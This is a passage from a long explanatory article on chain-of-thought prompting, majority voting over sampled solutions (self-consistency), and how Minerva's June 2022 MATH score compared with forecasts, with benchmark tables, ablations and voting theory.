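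Wei and colleagues concluded that the method only helps models with around 100 billion weights, but their table suggests that smaller models can benefit too. The method tripled the score of a PaLM model with 62 billion weights, which then did twice as well as a LaMDA model more than twice its size. Training matters as well as size. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, the method raised the GSM8K score of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 23.1% to 91.1%. Researchers also dispute whether abilities like this one appear suddenly as models grow.

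Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-weight PaLM to see what a larger model does better. The model had misunderstood the question in 20 of them, left out one step in 18, and made other errors in 7. The largest PaLM avoided many errors of each kind. For example, one problem asks how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8. But Wei and colleagues chose only problems that the smaller model had failed, so the comparison could not show whether the larger model failed any that the smaller one had solved.

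### Three variations that remove part of the method

The gain could have come from something simpler than reasoning in words, so Wei and colleagues tested three such explanations by changing what the examples contained. They give exact figures only for the largest LaMDA model because PaLM and GPT-3 were expensive to run, but PaLM's results on GSM8K followed a similar pattern.

| What the examples contain | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
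|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 30.7% | 38.6% | 43.6% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 46.6% | 57.9% |

Steps might help only because they lead the model to write down the right equation. Writing only the equation produced most of the gain on SVAMP and ASDiv, which have short problems, but none on GSM8K, so the words must contribute something there. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K questions are too complicated to turn into an equation all at once.

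The paper's example supports this claim less well than the paper suggests. Mike plays table tennis for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6, but the correct total is 9. The equation wrongly takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points, but it happens to equal 9, so the model would have got the problem right with a calculator. When the model writes only a single equation, it has to find the equation and also do all the arithmetic at once, and this test doesn't separate the two difficulties.

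A chain of thought might help only because a longer output gives the model more forward passes. One test replaced the reasoning in the examples with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed at the baseline, so extra passes alone did not help a model that had not learned to use them. But an equation is much shorter than a worded solution, so the dots gave the model fewer extra passes than a chain of thought would. The test also left open whether a model could learn to use such filler tokens through training, which later researchers tried.

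Another test put the same steps after the answer in each example, to check whether worked solutions in the prompt help just by bringing out relevant knowledge, whatever the model then writes. Accuracy again stayed near the baseline, which rules out an effect of the examples alone. This agrees with Reynolds and McDonell's point in 2021 that steps can only help if they come before the answer. The test does not show whether the steps have to be correct.

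### Examples written by other people

Scores from few-shot prompts can depend heavily on the choice of examples. To test for this, two other co-authors wrote their own steps for the same eight problems. With these, LaMDA solved 15.5% and 17.6% of GSM8K, a little more than with the original steps. With deliberately terse steps, it solved 11.1%. Wei and colleagues also tried three random sets of eight problems from the GSM8K training data, with solutions by crowdworkers who had no background in machine learning. LaMDA solved just under 13% with each set. All of these results were clearly above the 6.5% it scored when answering directly.

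Accuracy was less stable on some other tasks. In one, the model reads about people who either flip a coin or leave it alone, and must say whether it still shows heads. LaMDA got 99.6% of these right with the first author's steps, but 77.5% and 71.4% with those of the two colleagues. Two co-authors failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but with a third co-author's prompt the model did it perfectly. A low score may therefore only mean that nobody has found the right examples yet.

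### One hundred solutions, right and wrong

Wei and colleagues read 50 LaMDA solutions to GSM8K problems with correct final answers and 50 with wrong ones. Nearly all the correct answers followed from sound steps. Two were right by luck according to the main text, and one according to the appendix. In the printed example of a lucky answer, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are still sunbathing. The model calculated that 12 were swimming and 12 were in the cave, then gave the correct answer, 12, without subtracting.

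Wei and colleagues point out that wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right answer when the answer could be any number, but does so much more often on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They also leave open whether the written steps reflect how the network computes its answer.

Of the 50 wrong solutions, 4 contained only an arithmetic error, 8 used a wrong number in an otherwise correct argument, and 11 were missing one step. The other 27 needed major rewriting, mostly because the model had misunderstood the question. In one of these, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver. LaMDA subtracted 30 from 110 and concluded that 80 coins were silver. A calculator can't fix that kind of error, which explains why adding one raised LaMDA's score only from 14.3% to 17.8%.

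### "Let's think step by step"

In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the examples too (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022). They added one sentence to the prompt, "Let's think step by step", and used it unchanged on twelve sets of questions.

Without examples, a model has no pattern to follow for its final answer, so the method takes two stages:

1. The prompt contains the question and then, where the answer should begin, "Let's think step by step." The model continues with its reasoning.
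2. A program takes that whole text, including the model's reasoning, and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model runs again, and the program takes the first number it writes.

In the direct-answer baseline, the phrase used to prompt the answer came right after the question. The table shows results for text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 version that Wei and colleagues had also used.

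| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Two examples with steps | 84.8% | 41.3% |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

On GSM8K, the single sentence did about as well as two worked examples and far better than eight examples without steps. It also raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 12.5% to 43.0%. So the model does not learn to solve such problems from the examples, although eight good ones still help.

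The sentence did not improve results on two sets of easy arithmetic problems or on CommonsenseQA, where the model often wrote sensible reasoning but then chose several options instead of one.

It also made the model more likely than worked examples did to continue past the right answer. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. The model correctly worked out that he spent 81 dollars on the ride, but then subtracted this from the 117 dollars he had paid for all the tickets and answered 36.

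### How the baseline and earlier training affect the gain

Kojima and colleagues repeated most of the tests with a simpler phrase for extracting the answer, "The answer is". This made little difference on GSM8K, but on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it removed the whole gain from the sentence. With the first phrase, which asked for "Yes or No", the sentence seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. With the simpler phrase, accuracy was 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it. Guessing would score far above 12.7%, so most of those direct answers were probably in a form the program could not read. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that the baseline can even affect which models seem to benefit most.

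The gain was also larger for models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. When Kojima and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-3 on MultiArith, the sentence raised accuracy from 3.3% to 19.0% for the original model, from 8.0% to 47.8% for the first fine-tuned version, and from 17.7% to 78.7% for the second.

These figures also help show what GPT-3's early users could have achieved. The original model solved 44.3% of MultiArith problems when given eight worked examples, compared with 8.1% when the examples had only answers. It already had most of that ability in 2020, but nobody had measured it.

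### How much the wording mattered

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 different additions on the 600 MultiArith problems. These are some of them:

| Text added after the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
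| Nothing | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

The nine additions that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. The seven irrelevant or misleading ones stayed close to the baseline or fell below it, so adding any sentence at all isn't enough. But the addition doesn't have to be an explicit instruction. "First," did almost as well as the best wording, probably because a worked solution naturally follows it.

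Reynolds and McDonell had proposed the third sentence in the table in February 2021 without measuring its effect. On this later model, it raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

A general instruction can also be more reliable than worked examples from a different kind of task. When Kojima and colleagues put worked CommonsenseQA examples before MultiArith problems, the model solved only 27.0%. With the same examples, it solved 31.9% of AQuA problems, close to the 33.5% it solved with "Let's think step by step". CommonsenseQA and AQuA are both multiple-choice, so the model may have been copying the answer format more than the reasoning.

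### BIG-Bench Hard

In October 2022, Suzgun and colleagues asked whether language models failed some tasks only because they were prompted to answer directly. They started with BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), Suzgun and colleagues first dropped tasks that were awkward to score or had no human results, then dropped every task on which the best published model score beat the average human rater. The remaining 23 tasks, which include working out dates, evaluating logical expressions and following directions, became BIG-Bench Hard.

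Suzgun and colleagues wrote three worked examples for each task and tested PaLM, Codex and an instruction-following GPT-3. Codex had the highest average accuracy when it wrote steps. Writing steps improved its accuracy most on tasks with a definite procedure, such as evaluating logical expressions, but helped only slightly or even reduced accuracy on tasks about language. Schaeffer and colleagues ran Codex again and got accuracies close to the published ones on every task except sorting words.

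*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested a later version of GPT-3, which averaged about 72% with chain-of-thought prompting and beat the human average on a number of tasks. Models that answered directly had fallen short of the human average on all 23. On the tasks where the later version beat it, the earlier low scores were due to the prompt as well as the model. Li and colleagues then had the model write its steps partly as program code. A computer ran the lines it could, and the model predicted the results of the others. This raised the average to 84%, with near-perfect scores on some tasks that are hard to follow in words but trivial for a computer.

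Beating the average rater on one of these tasks is weaker evidence of reasoning than it sounds. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues point out in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) that 8 of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing scores well. Some tasks also have shortcuts. In one that asks which shape a set of drawing commands produces, three line commands always mean a triangle. By 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on the whole collection.

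The worked examples did not have to be sound. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the steps for all the tasks to be illogical but still end in the right answer. In one example, a double negative in a logical expression counts as a single one on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. On average, Codex did almost as well with these examples as with valid ones, and better than with direct answers. Three of the original prompts also contained mistakes, including one that gives −61 × −3 as 123 instead of 183. These results don't show that errors in the model's own steps are harmless, because a model can follow the form of a bad example and still reason correctly about a new question.

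## Majority voting over sampled solutions

Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each model generated one solution per problem, and a single bad step could make its answer wrong. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, March 2022) kept the same prompts but sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote over their final answers. This method, called self-consistency, needs no training and no verifier.

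### Forty solutions to one problem

The vote worked as in the cafeteria apples example, but with 40 independent samples per question. The temperature was 0.7 for PaLM and 0.5 for LaMDA, and both models sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each position. On arithmetic problems, the program took the first number after "The answer is" as each solution's final answer.

The paper illustrates this with a GSM8K problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes muffins with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she sells 9 eggs and makes $18. In the greedy solution, the model adds up the eggs she uses, 3 + 4 = 7, then mistakenly multiplies those 7 by $2 and answers $14.

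The first of three sampled solutions subtracts 3 and 4 from 16 in a single step and gets $18. The second sets up the correct calculation, 2 × (16 − 4 − 3), but works it out as $26. The third subtracts the breakfast eggs, then the muffin eggs, and also gets $18. The vote returns $18, even though the greedy answer and one of the three samples were wrong.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct solutions agree more often than incorrect ones. A problem may have several valid solutions, but they all end in the same answer, whereas mistakes can lead to many different answers. The vote doesn't check the steps. In another of their examples, two solutions correctly deny that Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the US, although one cites slightly wrong population figures.

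### The voting formula

If the m sampled solutions end in the answers a₁, …, aₘ, the vote returns

â = arg max over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if solution i ends in the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. "Arg max" means the answer with the most votes.

The count also estimates something about the model. Write r for a complete sequence of reasoning steps. The probability that the model answers question x with a, whatever steps it writes, is

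P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r, a | x)

The sum covers every possible sequence of steps, which is far too many to list. But the probability that a sampled solution ends in the answer *a* equals this sum, so the share of votes for *a* estimates it. If 24 of 40 solutions answer 18, the estimate for 18 is 60%.

Suppose the model's most probable solution has a probability of 5% and gives the answer 14, while a hundred others have a probability of 0.5% each and all give 18. A program that looks for the most probable solution returns 14. A majority vote will usually return 18, because the model gives that answer half the time.

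This also explains why voting works so well when a model writes out its steps. If the model answers directly with a single token, greedy decoding already picks the most probable answer, and voting could only produce the same one.

*It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) places majority voting in an older family of methods called minimum Bayes risk decoding. These methods choose the output with the lowest expected error, using the model's other outputs as stand-ins for the unknown correct one. If an error means that two final answers don't match, the best choice is the most frequent answer. With a different measure of error, the same idea can apply to summaries or translations, where two good outputs are rarely identical.

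### Results on GSM8K and other tests

The table compares greedy decoding with a majority vote over 40 sampled solutions. Both use prompts with worked steps. The vote scores are averages over ten runs.

| Test | LaMDA, greedy | LaMDA, vote | PaLM, greedy | PaLM, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.1% | 27.7% | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| MultiArith | 51.8% | 75.7% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| AQuA | 17.7% | 26.8% | 35.8% | 48.3% |
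| SVAMP | 38.9% | 53.3% | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| ASDiv | 49.0% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 81.9% |
| AddSub | 52.9% | 63.5% | 91.9% | 93.7% |
| StrategyQA | 65.4% | 67.8% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 57.9% | 63.1% | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| Last letters of four words | 8.2% | 8.2% | 65.8% | 70.8% |

On GSM8K, the vote gave PaLM about 236 more correct answers out of 1,319. PaLM had solved 17.9% with direct answers, so written steps and voting together more than quadrupled its score without changing a weight. The fine-tuned GPT-3 with a trained verifier had reached 55%. A later version of Codex did better still, rising from 60.1% to 78.0%. (The LaMDA baseline of 17.1% is higher than the 14.3% in the final version of Wei and colleagues' paper.)

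PaLM had little to gain from majority voting on MultiArith and AddSub because it already solved most of the problems. LaMDA gained nothing on the last-letter task, which it almost always got wrong, and the small UL2 model stayed at 0%, because voting can only help if some of the sampled answers are correct.

Voting also helped on some language tasks where chain-of-thought prompting alone lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with chain-of-thought prompting and 88.4% with chain-of-thought prompting and voting.

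Majority voting improved accuracy with several different prompts. With two other sets of worked examples, it raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 54.6% to 72.1% and from 54.0% to 70.4%. With no examples, only the instruction "Let's think step by step", it raised the score from 43.0% to 69.2%. Wang and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the example steps with random ones, leaving only the final answers correct. This lowered LaMDA's greedy score from 17.1% to 14.9%, but voting with the same faulty prompt still reached 23.4%.

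Majority voting helped much less when the examples contained only equations, raising LaMDA's accuracy from 5.0% to 6.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the short outputs, which give solutions fewer ways to differ.

### From 1 to 40 samples

A single sampled solution is usually worse than the greedy one, because the random draw sometimes picks a poor token. On AQuA, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding but 19.7% with one sample. Majority voting over five samples raised accuracy to 24.9%, and voting over 40 raised it to 26.9%. The first few votes therefore mostly recover the accuracy lost by sampling.

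Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which they say bring most of the gain with much less computation. That is optimistic for LaMDA, which scored 21.1% on GSM8K with 5 samples and 24.3% with 10. Five samples gave less than 40% of the gain from 40 samples, and ten gave about two thirds.

The winning answer's share of the vote also gives some indication of how far to trust it. On GSM8K, answers with a larger share were correct more often, so a user could treat a narrow win as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

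### Why counting beat weighting by probability

A plain count gives every sampled solution one vote, regardless of the probability the model assigned to it. Giving more weight to more probable solutions might work better, and Wang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with PaLM on GSM8K.

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no vote | 56.5% |
| Number of votes | 74.4% |
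| Sum of probabilities, adjusted for length | 74.1% |
| Sum of raw probabilities | 59.9% |
| Average of raw probabilities | 56.3% |
| Average of probabilities, adjusted for length | 22.1% |

The raw probability of a solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the solution gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of 40 tokens is about 68 times as probable as one of 80 tokens. If votes are weighted by raw probability, one short solution could outweigh all the others, even if it is short only because it leaves out a step.

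Weighting votes by raw probability also counts that probability twice. Sampling already produces likely solutions more often, so they get more votes before any weighting. Multiplying those votes by the probability moves the method back towards choosing the single most probable solution.

The adjustment for length replaces the product with a typical probability per token. For a solution with K tokens t₁, …, t_K, the weight is

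exp((1/K) Σₖ log P(tₖ | prompt, question, t₁…tₖ₋₁))

These weights were nearly equal for all solutions, so adding them up was almost the same as counting votes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could not distinguish well between its correct and incorrect solutions, which is why earlier researchers had trained verifiers. Averaging the weights gave very poor results because it ignores the number of votes, so an answer that appears once with a slightly higher weight beats an answer that appears 30 times.

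On an older version of Codex, they also tested a simpler method that samples the same number of solutions and returns the answer from the most probable one. It improved on greedy decoding, but by much less than voting did. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for the gap. Under idealised assumptions, voting has a smaller error than choosing by probability whenever it groups different correct solutions that reach the same answer.

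Researchers still disagree about other kinds of weights. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) has the model rate its confidence in each solution and finds that votes weighted this way need fewer samples. In the paper's motivating calculation, a model that is right 60% of the time needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy with a plain vote, but fewer than 10 if correct answers get twice the weight of wrong ones. The benefit depends on whether the ratings are that much higher for correct answers.

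*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found no benefit from weighting the votes. None of the 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model beat a plain count after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

### Voting across prompts and models

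Wang and colleagues also tested whether other sources of variety work as well as sampling. They put the worked examples in 40 different orders, decoded greedily each time and took a majority vote. This raised LaMDA's score on GSM8K from 17.1% to only 19.2%, while voting over 40 samples from one fixed prompt reached 27.7%. Voting over three different sets of examples gave 18.6%. With PaLM, voting over 40 sets of examples reached 58.9%, and combining them with sampling reached 75.4%, one percentage point above sampling alone.

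Voting over outputs from beam search, a decoding method that keeps several highly probable partial outputs at each step, was also less accurate than voting over samples. On AQuA, UL2 scored 24.2% with a vote among 40 beam search outputs and 26.9% with a vote among 40 samples. Beam search tends to produce similar outputs.

Majority voting did badly when the votes came from different models. Combining greedy answers from PaLM and LaMDA gave an accuracy of 36.9%, far below PaLM's own 56.5%. With only two voters, every disagreement is a tie, and if a coin toss decides ties, the expected accuracy is the average of the two models' scores, which is 36.8%. Adding a third model, an older Codex that scored 14.6% alone, gave 33.3%. These results show that weak models can lower the accuracy of a strong one, but not how well several equally good models would do.

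### With many samples, the vote finds the model's most probable answer

The results so far show that voting helped, but not how much more samples could achieve. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved that the accuracy of a vote approaches a fixed limit. For a test with m questions xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, that limit is

(1/m) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = arg max over y of P(y | xᵢ)]

where P(y | xᵢ) is the sum over reasoning paths from the voting formula. In words, the limit is the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is correct. The difference between the expected accuracy with n samples and this limit shrinks exponentially as n grows.

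The proof first considers a single question. Let y* be the most probable answer, and let δ be the difference between its probability and that of the second most probable answer.

1. The vote can miss y* only if some other answer gets at least as many votes.
2. Compare y* with one rival. Each sample adds 1 to the lead of y* if it gives y*, subtracts 1 if it gives the rival, and otherwise changes nothing. On average the lead grows by at least δ per sample.
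3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded terms can stray from its average. It implies that the rival catches up with a probability of at most exp(−nδ²/2).
4. Answers have a maximum length, so there is a finite number A of possible answers. Adding up the chances for all rivals gives a total of at most A × exp(−nδ²/2), which goes to zero as n grows.
5. These totals also have a finite sum over all n. By a standard result, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the vote then almost surely misses y* only a finite number of times as samples accumulate. Repeating the argument for every question gives the limit for the whole test.

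The argument holds only if one answer is more probable than every other, an assumption that *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) states explicitly in its version of the result. If two answers tie for most probable, the vote does not converge on either one, however many samples are drawn.

The formula squares the gap δ, so halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. The proof does not refer to the correct answer. More samples make the vote more likely to select the model's most probable answer, which improves accuracy only on questions where that answer is right.

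### Two problems with a 40% chance of success

Two invented problems show how much the result of majority voting depends on the distribution of wrong answers. On both, a single sample is right 40% of the time. On problem A, six wrong answers each come up 10% of the time. On problem B, one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time and another 10%. A random draw decides ties.

With three votes, the correct answer wins outright if it appears at least twice. The chance of that is the same for both problems:

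3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

The correct answer can also win a three-way tie, which occurs when one sample is correct and the other two give different wrong answers. It wins such a tie a third of the time. On problem A, the chance of a tie is 3 × 0.4 × (0.6² − 6 × 0.1²) = 0.36, which adds 0.12 to the correct answer's chance of winning. On problem B, the chance of a tie is 3 × 0.4 × (2 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.12, which adds 0.04.

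| Number of votes | Problem A: wrong answers spread out | Problem B: one wrong answer ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 47.2% | 39.2% |
| 40 | about 99% | about 25% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 0% |

Pass@1 is the same for both problems, so it can't predict how voting will affect accuracy. Accuracy also changes more slowly with the number of samples on problem B, because the top two answers are only 10 percentage points apart, compared with 30 on problem A.

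Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues proved bounds for both situations in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025). If the correct answer is the most probable, with probability p₁, the chance that the vote misses it after N samples is at most the sum of exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²) over all wrong answers k. For problem A with 40 samples, this guarantees at least 89% accuracy. If some wrong answer has a higher probability pₖ, the chance that the correct answer wins is at most exp(−N(√pₖ − √p₁)²). For problem B with 1,000 samples, this bound is about 0.4%.

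Ties matter a lot when there are only three votes, and less when there are more. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) found ties in about 4% to 5% of the majority votes it examined.

A benchmark contains problems of both types, so gains on some can hide losses on others. If half the problems were like A and half like B, a single sample would score 40% and 40 votes about 62%, but the score would then fall towards 50% as more votes were added. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) describe the general pattern, in which accuracy levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is correct and can fall as it approaches that level. Researchers have since measured declines of this kind.

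PaLM's large gain on GSM8K suggests that many of the benchmark's problems were more like A, where greedy decoding missed the correct answer but it was common enough among the samples to win the vote. The correct answer may win less easily with newer models, because their wrong answers may match more often. Althoubi switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and found in all ten comparisons that two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with the mode on.

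### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet analyzed how accurate a jury is when it decides between two verdicts by majority vote. If the jurors judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, a larger jury is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

On problem A, each sample is right only 40% of the time, so Condorcet's original theorem does not apply. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to plurality votes among more than two options. Each voter must be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, but the probability of choosing correctly can be well below one half. In one example, voters choose the correct option with a probability of 35%, one wrong option with 20% and three others with 15% each. The correct option is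 the sole winner 50.6% of the time with 11 voters, 88.3% with 51 and 97.4% with 101.

Adding votes improves accuracy more slowly when a wrong answer is almost as likely as the correct one, as on problem B. When each sample has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer and 35% and 25% chances of giving two wrong ones, a vote over 51 samples is correct only 60.5% of the time, and a vote over 1,001 samples is correct 96.5% of the time.

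Jurors are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never talk to each other may still have heard the same lying witness. They then tend to make similar errors, which a larger jury doesn't correct. The entry describes a more realistic theorem for two options, in which the evidence is misleading in some cases. A very large jury is then right only in the cases where the shared evidence points to the correct option, and in half of those where it points to neither.

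Votes from a language model are closer to this second kind of jury. The samples for a given question are statistically independent, since each run makes its own random draws, and Bay and Yearick measured almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem. But every sample comes from the same weights and the same prompt. If these make a wrong answer the most probable one, every run has the same bias. More runs then give a more exact count of what the model tends to answer, but no new evidence that the answer is wrong.

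## Minerva's score on MATH in June 2022 and the forecasts it exceeded

By the spring of 2022, written steps and majority voting had raised PaLM's score on GSM8K to 74.4%. The problems in MATH are harder, and the best published score on them was still the 6.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues got from GPT-2 in 2021. On 30 June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3% on MATH, when forecasters had expected about 13%.

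Most of this jump came from extra training, though people sometimes credit chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting alone. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) leave some room for this mistake in *Minerva*, the announcement on Google's research blog. They attribute the results to worked examples, written steps and voting in one sentence, but put the choice of training data first in another. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain more clearly that training on mathematical text makes the model significantly better, and that prompting and voting then improve it further.

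### PaLM, trained further on mathematical text

Lewkowycz and colleagues made Minerva by training the three PaLM models further on 38.5 billion tokens, about half from scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv and half from web pages containing formulas. They kept the mathematical notation, which programs that prepare web text for training often strip out, so the models could learn from the formulas as well as the words around them. The largest model trained for 29 days and processed only about 26 billion of the tokens.

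This training text was general material rather than practice for MATH. When Lewkowycz and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest Minerva on MATH's own training problems, its best score was 13.4%, down from 14.1% without the fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning raised the smallest PaLM from 1.5% to 5.6%, still far below Minerva.

The prompt contained four MATH problems with worked solutions. In one, Terrell lifts two 20-pound weights 12 times and wants to know how many times he must lift two 15-pound weights to lift the same total weight. The solution calculates the total as 480 pounds and divides it by 30 to get 16. Each solution ends with "The final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct", so that a program can find the answer in the model's output. Minerva had no calculator. For the majority vote, Lewkowycz and colleagues sampled up to 256 solutions to each problem.

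### How much came from training and how much from voting

| Model | Weights (billions) | One answer | Majority vote | Gain from voting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 | 1.5% | – | – |
| Minerva | 8 | 14.1% | 25.4% | 11.3 |
| Minerva | 62 | 27.6% | 43.4% | 15.8 |
| PaLM | 540 | 8.8% | – | – |
| Minerva | 540 | 33.6% | 50.3% | 16.7 |

The largest Minerva scored 41.5 percentage points more on MATH than the PaLM model it came from. Extra training raised the score from 8.8% to 33.6%, about 60% of the gain, and majority voting added the other 16.7 points.

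How much of the gain is credited to training and how much to voting depends somewhat on which is counted first. Here training is counted first, so the gain from voting is measured on a model that already solves a third of the problems. Voting among PaLM's own answers would probably have added less, since the weakest Minerva model gained the least from voting.

Comparing PaLM with Minerva doesn't show how much chain-of-thought prompting contributed on MATH, because both models wrote out their steps. The contribution may well have been large for Minerva, and the extra training may have helped partly by making the written steps reliable enough to be useful. But with written steps alone, PaLM scored only 8.8%.

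With majority voting over 256 samples, the 62-billion-weight Minerva scored 43.4%, almost 10 points more than the 540-billion-weight model scored with one answer. But the vote took almost 30 times as much computation. The computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so one answer from the larger model takes about as much as nine from the smaller one.

The popular account is closer to the truth on other tests. On GSM8K, Minerva with voting reached 78.5%, only about 4 points more than PaLM with voting. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, the largest PaLM scored 58.7%, Minerva 63.9%, and Minerva with voting 75.0%. The last gain reflects written reasoning as well as voting, because the score without voting came from taking the option to which the model gave the highest probability, without having it write out its reasoning first. The extra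 training probably mattered more on MATH because its problems require knowledge of topics such as determinants and geometric series, which a model must already have learned.

### Where the vote stopped helping

A relatively small number of samples gave most of the benefit of voting. On MATH, Lewkowycz and colleagues got 97% of the accuracy of their largest number of samples with only 64, and on GSM8K 16 were enough to do the same. They roughly estimated that 64 samples reliably identify the most common answer if it leads the runner-up by about 25 percentage points, so more samples matter only when the lead is smaller.

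Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples has the right answer, kept rising as k grew. With 256 samples, it reached 84.5% for the 62-billion-weight model, nearly twice the share that majority voting got right. The right answer was among the five most common answers on 64.9% of the problems. The model therefore often produced correct answers that lost the vote.

Minerva's own probabilities did not help identify correct solutions. Lewkowycz and colleagues scored 23.8% by returning the most probable of the sampled solutions, compared with 42.0% by majority voting under the same simple answer check. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar gap on GSM8K.

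### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Some of the answers counted in the 84.5% were correct by luck. In one MATH problem, the solver must count the integers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. There are 226 integers, four of them are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), and the answer is 222. Minerva cubed 25 and 250, took their logarithms, got both logarithms wrong, and used them to compute that there were 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 cubes. It then subtracted 4 from 226 and got full credit for answering 222.

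Lewkowycz and colleagues first checked how common this was by reading the 62-billion-weight model's solutions to 100 problems, 20 from each difficulty level, all written with greedy decoding. They estimated that about 8% of the solutions with the right final answer had wrong or incomplete reasoning. The rate was under 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, though 20 problems per level is too few for precise figures. An overall rate of 8% is too low to change the headline result much.

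The problem is worse for pass@256, since a model with 256 attempts has many chances to be lucky. There were about 2,000 problems on which the correct answer appeared but lost the vote, and on 270 of them it appeared only once. The researchers read 25 of those single correct answers:

| What they found | Share of the 25 |
|---|---|
| Correct solution | 44% |
| Correct, but with steps left out | 16% |
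| Right approach with a minor mistake | 16% |
| Wrong method | 16% |
| Right answer to a problem that required reading a graph, with faulty reasoning | 8% |

They put the share of false successes at roughly 30% and concluded that the model could really solve at least 68% of MATH in 256 attempts. The last three rows of the table add up to 40%, which would lower the estimate to about 64%. But answers that appear only once are probably the least trustworthy, so the true figure could also be higher. On either estimate, the model solved at least 20 percentage points more of the test than majority voting answered correctly.

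The researchers also checked whether Minerva had memorised the test. They took the 100 correctly solved problems on which the model's sampled answers agreed most and searched for them in the mathematical web pages in the training data. They found none, although some MATH problems are on the web. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and it did about as well on the changed versions. The sample is small, but the result would be hard to explain if the model had mostly been reciting solutions.

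### The forecasts for June 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley and a co-creator of MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate predictions. Forecasters gave probability distributions for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. A score counted if a paper or an AI company had reported it by that date, and the rules explicitly allowed models to write intermediate steps.

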